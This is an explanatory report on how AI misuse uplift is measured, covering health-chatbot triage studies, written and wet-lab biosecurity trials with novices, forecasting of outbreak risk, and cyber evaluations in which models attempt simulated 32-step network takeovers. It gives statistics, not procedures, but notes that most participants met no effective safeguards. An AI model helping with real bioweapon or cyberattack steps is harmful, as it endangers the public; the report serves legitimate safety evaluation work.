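Some studies test the model without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, though that rate may depend on how the clinicians wrote the cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but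 all three made major safety errors.

Models also have trouble getting the facts they need by asking questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), junior doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors asked fewer questions and diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models.

Better design may help with this step. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that led users through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The tools were offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. The study did not measure whether users made better medical decisions, so it can't show whether the Oxford result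 still holds.

A family doctor who worked on the Oxford trial argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. Tests without users can show that a model still gives bad advice, but not whether people have become better at getting good advice from it.

### Novices on biosecurity tasks

Evaluators of misuse worry about a more persistent user, who might spend hours on a problem and consult several models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people under conditions closer to that situation. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both legitimate research and weapons, and "in silico" means the work was all done on a computer.

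The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions from six task sets over two months. They could use language models on alternate tasks and had only the web and other ordinary sources on the rest. The other 47 had technical or scientific backgrounds and could program. They worked on two sets of longer coding tasks, typically one task each, either with models or without. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

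Participants had up to an hour and a half per question on four of the written sets, and up to four or six hours on the other two. They had up to five hours on most coding tasks and up to 13 hours on the longest. Participants with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. The table gives average scores for four of the sets, including the one where models did not help.

| Task set | Time limit | Without models | With models |
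|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (one of three tasks) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Adjusted accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with models, which is about 3.4 times as high, or a gain of 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, but novices with models still failed about four times in five. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate than controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, like the 1.76 in the Oxford trial.

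The study may also have missed differences in the effect between people, because only ten people answered the six written sets. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them before, so complete beginners might have gained less.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the virology test and 41.3% to 31.0% on the pathogen test, but scored lower on a molecular biology test, with 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no models. A novice with a model and plenty of time can therefore match a hurried expert on written questions, which is worrying but doesn't mean that models can replace expertise.

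Models working alone often did even better than the novices using them. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, they scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. On the pathogen test, the average model did as well as the novices.

Novices did best against the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But the study used only 18 of these questions, so the difference is about one correct answer. The researchers also stopped using the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online. This result is weak evidence that novices add anything to a model.

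Novices may have lost marks by trusting the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and those who deferred to the model more tended to do better. Checking may not have helped because participants often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. When they used models and reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure comes from largely automated coding of participants' written comments, so it may include people who met refusals but didn't mention them.

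### What a written task set leaves out

Each question in the study stated what the problem was, and three of the sets also included a list of statements from which participants chose the correct ones. Someone attempting the real task would have no such list and might not realise that anything had gone wrong. Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, notes in its summary that people would still have to turn any knowledge into real-world action. They would have to obtain materials, handle equipment and avoid attention, and the scores don't measure any of these steps. Laboratory trials can test some of them.

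A set of tasks can also miss help that a model would give in practice. On Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the group with models did no better than the control group. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants no longer had to find the paper. If so, the task left out one of the main ways a model helps. A single task with about 15 participants can't establish this, but evaluators should be careful about what they give the control group.

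Several differences between the studies could explain why the Oxford participants gained nothing from chatbots while Zhang and colleagues' novices gained a lot. The Oxford control group could look up common illnesses on good public websites, whereas people without models rarely answered the virology questions correctly. The novices had hours per task and newer models, and ten of them had two months of practice. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each for the whole study. No experiment has separated these explanations, so neither result can be used as a general rate for converting a model's score into a user's score.

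### Errors in both directions

Novices today often achieve less with a model than its test score would suggest. An evaluator who used the Oxford models' 94.9% score to predict how well their users would do would have overestimated by about 60 percentage points. The same mistake in a misuse evaluation would overstate the danger from casual users.

A trial with novices can understate what the same people could do after some practice. On the molecular biology test, a participant who pasted each question into a good model and copied the reply could have expected to score almost twice as high as the novices did. This habit requires no biological knowledge and could spread without any change to the model. Developers who rely on novices' scores at the time of release are therefore partly assuming that users won't learn to use the model better.

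Users can copy a question into the model only if somebody has already written it. In a real project they have to work out what to ask, so even a novice who has practised using the model might do much worse than its test score suggests. This limit may matter less as AI agents take over more of the questioning and checking.

Skilled users might also exceed the model's score by giving it better tools, as the Naptime researchers did, or by asking it better questions. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which people correctly answered questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in 49% of them. Some of these successes must have been luck, since the questions were multiple-choice, but in others the user's wording may have drawn out an answer that the standard prompt missed. In the biosecurity study, the scores of novices with models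 kept rising over the hours on most task sets, while the control group's scores hardly changed. People using a model can therefore do better or worse than its written score.

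## What did the largest laboratory trial show?

Making a virus takes hands-on work that written tests don't cover. Until recently, the few public trials of novices doing such work with language models were very small or very short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one. In that trial, 153 novices, half of them with language models, had eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the people with models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the trial's other results suggest that the models probably helped a little.

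### How the trial worked

The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues recruited adults through local universities, social media and community events, and accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Undergraduates made up 81% of the sample, and half the participants came from biological fields.

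The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so those filters can't explain the result. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the assignment.

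Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out how to do each task and which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

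Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups, so the scientists who tested them didn't know which participants had used models. Success depended on measurements such as cell counts and DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but they didn't yet know who had used models.

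By measuring physical results, the trial avoided relying on ratings, but it made the other three substitutions from the email example:

- The virus was harmless and cannot reproduce on its own. It is also generally considered simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial.
- Students took the place of attackers.
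- The trial covered only part of the workflow. The researchers supplied the premises, equipment and materials, and simplified the cloning task. They also supplied the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to continue with DNA they had assembled themselves.

Completing the three core tasks therefore doesn't show that someone could have built a dangerous virus independently. The supplied laboratory made success easier for both groups, but its effect on uplift is harder to judge, because the trial couldn't measure whether models would have helped people find suppliers or set up a laboratory.

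### What the participants achieved

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

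| Outcome | With models | Without models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

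The evidence of a benefit was clearest for cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059, one-sided test for improvement). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025).

That second comparison is less reliable than it looks because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups, even though random assignment made the full groups comparable. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing four individual tasks, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The timing result is better evidence because it includes everyone. People with models succeeded at cell culture about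 six days earlier on average, with a 95% interval from one to eleven days.

People with models also got further through the tasks that few finished. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the last one in molecular cloning was reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can persist to the end. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

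This progress would matter if people who get further in eight weeks are more likely to succeed eventually. Hong and colleagues suggest that they are, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

Because few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

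These estimates use more of the data than the main result does, so they are probably a better guide to the size of the effect. But they assume that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. More than three-quarters of the successes came from cell culture and the warm-up, so the estimate for a "typical" task depends heavily on the two easiest tasks.

### Why did benchmarks suggest a larger effect?

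The written study by Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models. In that study, novices with models succeeded about 3.4 times as often as those without (an odds ratio of 4.16). That is well above the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42.

The difference between 3.4 and 1.42 doesn't measure how much less models help in the laboratory than on written tasks, because the studies used different tasks, participants and time limits, and their sets of models were not identical. The written tasks also left more room for improvement, since novices without models got only about 5% of the answers right. In the laboratory, 55% of people without models succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8.

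Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more success in the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture, although cell culture involves judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Benchmarks overstate the help novices will get if novices can't use good answers, but the trial understates what people with more practice could do if its participants merely lacked practice.

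The trial offers only limited evidence on how much practice matters. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the interval was wide enough to include a substantial benefit from heavier use. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide such a benefit.

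Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models became less confident that the models helped, while those without access became more confident that models would have helped.

The models' mistakes are another possible explanation. In the cloning task, they frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge (skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words) was not the only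 barrier.

The results for cell culture also suggest that tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier than expected. Hong and colleagues had thought this task would be difficult because a mentor usually teaches people sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye. More than half of the participants without models still managed it with nobody to teach them.

Better models can correct wrong advice, but a shortage of manual skill could continue to hold novices back even if the advice were perfect. Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Their analysis tests only the advice, so it doesn't show how many more novices would succeed by following it.

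### What can a null result support?

The trial's main result was null, meaning that it found no statistically significant effect. The strength of this evidence about the models depends on the trial's power, which is the chance that it would have found an effect of a given size if there was one.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to have 90% power, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. They also expected 58.5% of people without models to succeed at molecular cloning, but only 18% did. Because only nine people in total completed the core tasks, the trial was much less able to detect a difference than planned.

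The researchers later calculated the trial's statistical power using the success rate they had observed without models, which was 6.6%. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial had a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, it had a 73% chance.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that models have no effect and that they double the odds. If there is no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will give a non-significant result 95% of the time. If models double the odds, it will do so 64% of the time. After a non-significant result, the probability of no effect is therefore

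0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) ≈ 60%.

It has risen only from 50% to 60%. For someone choosing between no effect and a tripling, the probability of no effect rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or about 78%.

These calculations use only the fact that the result was not significant. That would also have been true if the trial had found a benefit just short of significance, but the group with models did slightly worse. Given nine successes in total, the chance that exactly four would be in the group with models is about 25% if models have no effect, 11% if they double the odds of success and 4% if they triple them. Repeating the calculations with these figures gives somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect.

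| Alternative to "no effect" | Power | Probability of no effect, given non-significance | Probability of no effect, given the actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models double the odds | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Models triple the odds | 73% | 78% | 86% |

All four probabilities assume a starting probability of 50%, and each compares no effect with a single alternative, so they don't measure the evidence for smaller benefits. With so few successes, an increase of 1.3 or 1.4 times, as the pooled analysis suggests, would be very hard to distinguish from no effect.

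The strength of the evidence also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the core tasks runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large additional share of these novices to finish in eight weeks. But the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out that models doubled a small chance of success. A developer could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but not as evidence that they gave beginners no help.

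### How well did experts predict the result?

The trial also tested people's expectations of how much models could help novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates before seeing the results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks and the ratios calculated from them.

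| | Without models | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters were too optimistic about novices in both groups and overestimated the benefit of models. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' forecasts imply the smallest ratio of any forecaster group in the table, close to the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They seem to have overestimated how easily beginners could do the work more than how much models would help. There were only 17 virologists, so this could be chance, and the differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

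The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision makes sense because the trial was weak evidence about one of several things that would have to go right for an attacker.

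Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a more worrying result would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%, so even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double the estimated risk. The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Most of them had misjudged the first trial, so these predictions are a weak basis for planning.

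### Objections to the trial

Critics argue that novices were the wrong people to study. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. People with some training may need a model only to fill particular gaps, and they can tell good advice from bad. They might therefore benefit from models long before novices do, in which case a trial of novices would detect the danger too late.

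Defenders of novice trials reply that there are vastly more novices than trained biologists, so novices could account for more of the total risk even if each one is much less likely to succeed. The trial can't settle this because it included no experienced biologists. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, accepts in a post for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, that the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

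Another objection is that the trial restricted how participants could get help and study. They could read internet forums but not post on them, and they couldn't email or message anyone for advice or study the tasks between sessions. A real attacker could write to a professor under a plausible pretext or spend every evening reading.

The researchers imposed these limits to study novices working without help from other people. The limits applied to both groups, so they don't undermine the comparison, but they do mean it applies to fewer situations. Critics propose a trial in which both groups can use every realistic source of help but only one can use models. That trial could find less uplift, because human advisers might supply what the people without models lacked. It could also find more, if models helped people ask their advisers better questions.

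The third complaint is that the models are out of date. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was still running, according to METR. Righetti thinks such trials may understate real capabilities, partly because even the models that participants used could become more helpful as people learn to use them and other companies build tools around them.

Active Site calls its result a snapshot of mid-2025 and says it is committed to repeating the work. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can run on every new model. He puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for the written benchmark LAB-Bench. He thinks the delay between trials is acceptable only if developers can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once they publish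 its weights.

By autumn 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The success rate without models should remain a useful baseline for some time, because it depends on people and the web. The 5.2% success rate for people with models has probably become outdated much faster.

### Is statistical significance the right aim?

A much smaller study led its researchers to question whether laboratory trials should aim for statistically significant results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the web, and five could use only the web. They had two attempts at a common, harmless procedure that takes about three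 days and makes bacteria produce a protein.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had completed all three days. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it. The researchers helped anyone who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what either group could have done without that help.

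Observing people at work was more informative. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and many found it distracting. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model rarely made this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should put "description over power". They argue that a formal test of whether uplift occurred doesn't make sense, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They say a good study would instead record which mistakes people make and how far they get at each stage, so that others can see how a model changes what people do. They add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

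The red-button mistake supports the case for close observation, since comparing success rates would not have revealed it. But researchers still need a control group large enough to show what people can do without a model. In the larger trial, 69% of participants with models succeeded at cell culture. Someone who watched only those participants might have given the models most of the credit, but 55% of participants without models also succeeded, so most of the successes would probably have happened anyway. To decide whether to release a model, developers also need some estimate of how much it helps.

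The two approaches are compatible. Hong and colleagues compared success rates but also recorded conversations, searches and progress through each task, so others could later find the models' mistakes. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend running one or more large trials to find out where models help, then building tests of those points that evaluators can repeat cheaply on each new model. Such tests would show whether a new model still gives the advice that misled people in 2025. Evaluators would still need another laboratory trial to find out whether better advice helps more novices succeed.

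## What is lost when only part of a workflow is tested?

The laboratory trial covered only some of the steps an attacker would have to complete, and the email trial covered just one. A partial workflow can overstate or understate the danger, depending largely on how much the AI helps with the missing steps.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a fraud has three steps. A fraudster working without AI has a 50% chance of finding a suitable victim, a 40% chance of writing an email that convinces the victim, and a 30% chance of collecting the money. If success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance of completing the whole fraud is

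0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

Suppose a chatbot doubles a fraudster's chance of writing a convincing email, from 40% to 80%, and the company tests only that step. The table compares that result with three scenarios for the whole fraud.

| What is measured | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email alone | 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points |
| Whole fraud, if the chatbot helps only with the email | 6% | 12% | 2 | 6 points |
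| Whole fraud, if it also doubles the chance of collecting the money | 6% | 24% | 4 | 18 points |
| Whole fraud, if its bad advice halves the chance of collecting the money | 6% | 6% | 1 | 0 points |

If the chatbot doesn't affect the untested steps, testing the email alone gives the correct uplift ratio. But it greatly exaggerates the absolute risk, because 80% of assisted fraudsters write a good email and only 12% get the money. It also exaggerates the difference between assisted and unassisted fraudsters, which is 40 percentage points for the email but 6 for the whole fraud. A company that has tested only one step can therefore defend its ratio more easily than its difference.

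If the chatbot does affect a missing step, both figures are wrong. Under these assumptions, the ratio for the whole fraud is the product of the ratios for the separate steps. An AI system that makes success 1.2 times as likely at each of ten steps makes success at the whole task about 6.2 times as likely (1.2¹⁰). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning trials around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. Ten separate trials could each find an uplift far below 5 even though the uplift for the whole task was above it.

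### Retries, other routes and skilled people

Fraudsters can often retry a step they fail, which reduces how much they gain from a chatbot that makes each attempt more likely to succeed. If they can attempt each of the three steps up to five times, and each attempt is independent, their chance of completing the fraud without AI rises from 6% to 74%. A chatbot that doubles the chance of writing a convincing email on each attempt raises it only to 81%. This is about 1.1 times the chance without AI, compared with twice the chance if they had only one attempt at each step.

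But an AI system can also make it faster to try again. Suppose a chatbot writes no better than the fraudster, but is quick enough to allow five attempts at every step instead of one. The fraudster's chance of success then rises from 6% to 74%, although a trial that allowed only one attempt would have shown no uplift. Retries help less when failures have a common cause, or when a failed attempt alerts the victim's bank.

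There may also be more than one way to complete a step. Suppose the fraudster can collect the money by either of two methods, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 51%, and the whole fraud succeeds 10.2% of the time. If the chatbot doubles only the second method's chance of working, the whole fraud succeeds 14.4% of the time, but a trial of the first method would show no effect. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warns that misuse studies generally have this problem, because researchers have to restrict the routes to study anything.

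If almost nobody can complete one step, that step affects the overall chance of success more than any other. If the chance of collecting the money is one in a thousand, the fraud succeeds 0.02% of the time, and a perfect email would raise that to only 0.05%. An AI system that raised the chance of collecting the money to one in ten would make the fraud a hundred times as likely to succeed. Evaluators who do that step for their participants, to save time or to keep the study safe, can't detect this change.

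Multiplying the success rates for each step also gives the wrong answer when every step depends on the same person's skill. Suppose one person in ten is skilled and completes each of three steps 90% of the time, while everyone else completes each step 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 18%, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.6%. But the true rate for the whole task is 7.4%, about 13 times as high, because skilled people account for nearly all the completed tasks.

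The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how large the error from multiplying separate success rates can be. Among participants with access to models, 69% succeeded at cell culture, 16% at molecular cloning and 18% at virus production, which multiply to 2.0%. The product for participants without models is 1.2%. At those rates, two or three of the 153 participants would be expected to complete all three tasks, but nine did, probably because some people were better at laboratory work in general or attended more sessions. Participants with models would also be expected to succeed about 1.7 times as often as those without. The observed ratio was 0.79, though it is based on only nine successes.

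Evaluators therefore can't reliably estimate the success rate for a whole operation by combining studies in which different people do different steps. They need at least some participants who attempt the whole sequence. Some experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest also measuring each sub-task within a long task, which would show where people fail even if hardly anyone finishes.

### Grading plans instead of actions

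Some of the best-known studies of AI and biological weapons did not require participants to carry anything out. In a red-team exercise that RAND published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With 15 teams, the exercise could have detected only a large effect, and its language models are now several generations old.

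In 2025 Anthropic also tested whether its models helped people write plans for acquiring biological weapons. The RAND exercise had the lowest ratio in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, at 0.94, and Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 2.5. The models had improved between the two studies, but the tasks and scoring also differed, so the gap between the ratios doesn't measure that improvement.

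Planning is only one step of an attack. If a model made a workable plan 2.5 times as likely and also doubled the chance of carrying it out, the overall chance of success would be 5 times as high, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying uplift. If the model's bad laboratory advice instead halved the chance of carrying out the plan, the overall chance would be 1.25 times as high. A trial that tested only planning couldn't distinguish these cases, because it would measure the same 2.5-fold increase in both.

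Even this calculation treats a ratio of marks as a ratio of probabilities. A plan that earns 90% of the marks can still fail because of its one mistake, and the faults in a plan that earns half of them may all be ones its author would notice and correct once work began. People carrying out a plan can also ask the model about problems as they arise, and a trial that ends with a written document leaves out that help.

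Readers often can't tell how much of an operation a developer's trial covered. Paskov and colleagues, citing Anthropic as an example, say that published uplift studies often omit important details of their methods for safety reasons. One expert complained that the reports developers publish with their models don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or did a long planning exercise. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise the existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

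### Isolated challenges in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test much more of an attack, because they can build a computer network for a model to break into. But most tests of models' hacking ability have used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute), Ghanem (2025) writes that these challenges lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

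Studies with human participants often divide attacks in the same way. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that AISI commissioned, in which 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges in areas such as network operations and finding software flaws. This design can show which kinds of task AI helps with and at which skill levels, but not how many participants could have carried out an attack from start to finish.

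Models can succeed far more often on isolated challenges than on a whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for two models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the six longest isolated tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, an updated Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Both models had up to 40 times as much text to work with in the simulation, so a tighter text limit can't explain their lower success rate.

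### Finding the costly steps of an attack

Evaluators who can't test every step can try to choose the steps that matter most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of doing this at Google DeepMind. It starts from the observation that some stages of an attack have always been slow or needed rare expertise, which has kept complex attacks out of most people's reach. On this view, the main danger from AI is that it could make those stages faster or reduce the expertise they need.

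The benefit of speeding up one step depends on how much of the total time that step takes. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work: 80 to find an unknown flaw in a program and 20 for everything else. An AI system that cuts the time for finding the flaw by 90% reduces the total to 28 days, while one that cuts everything else by 90% reduces it only to 82 days. Tests of just the affected steps would show the same 90% reduction for both systems, but the first would help an attacker far more.

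The framework has four stages. The researchers first analyse more than 12,000 real cases of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks, and identify seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malicious software. Next, they look for the bottlenecks in each kind, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each phase costs. They then choose tests for those bottlenecks, and finally combine the results into a score for how much the model could reduce an attacker's costs.

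The researchers used 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from the company Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, solved 11, including 6 of the 10 in the two easiest groups, 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection and related skills, 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. Much of cyber evaluation focuses on exploiting flaws, and an evaluator who tested only that would have missed the model's apparent strengths. The comparison between skills is rough because the challenges for each may not have been equally hard.

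The product of the four rates, 0.08%, isn't a meaningful estimate of the chance of completing an attack that needs all four skills, because the rates come from unrelated challenges and a real attacker could retry or choose an easier target. The model also had only 30 commands for each challenge, which might be too few for a long task. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that this model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that the frontier models of the time mainly offered speed and scale. That conclusion is now out of date, but their argument for concentrating on bottlenecks doesn't depend on which model was tested.

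The method's main weakness is that it relies on past attacks, almost all of them planned by people, to estimate how much effort each step takes. An AI agent may find a different step difficult, or take a route that people avoided because it was tedious. The researchers also accept that their estimates of effort are subjective. In addition, a solve rate doesn't directly measure how much effort a model saves. A model that solves a challenge 40% of the time might save an attacker weeks or almost nothing, depending on how long the step takes without it.

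### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI tests whole sequences of steps with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, by the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April 2026. That version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

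The steps of the attack follow one another, and an average of 16 out of 32 doesn't show where each attempt ended. Three very different sets of ten attempts would all give this average, so it isn't enough to conclude that the model had about a 50% chance of completing the attack.

| How the ten attempts go | Average steps | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt stops after step 16 | 16 | 0 |
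| Every step has the same 95.3% chance of success | 16 | About 2 |
| Five attempts fail at the first step and five finish | 16 | 5 |

Opus 4.6 completed none of its attempts, so its record is closer to the top row than to the bottom one. Even a model that succeeded at each step 95.3% of the time would complete all 32 steps in only about a fifth of its attempts. The average also gives every step equal weight, although the second half of the attack may be much harder than the first.

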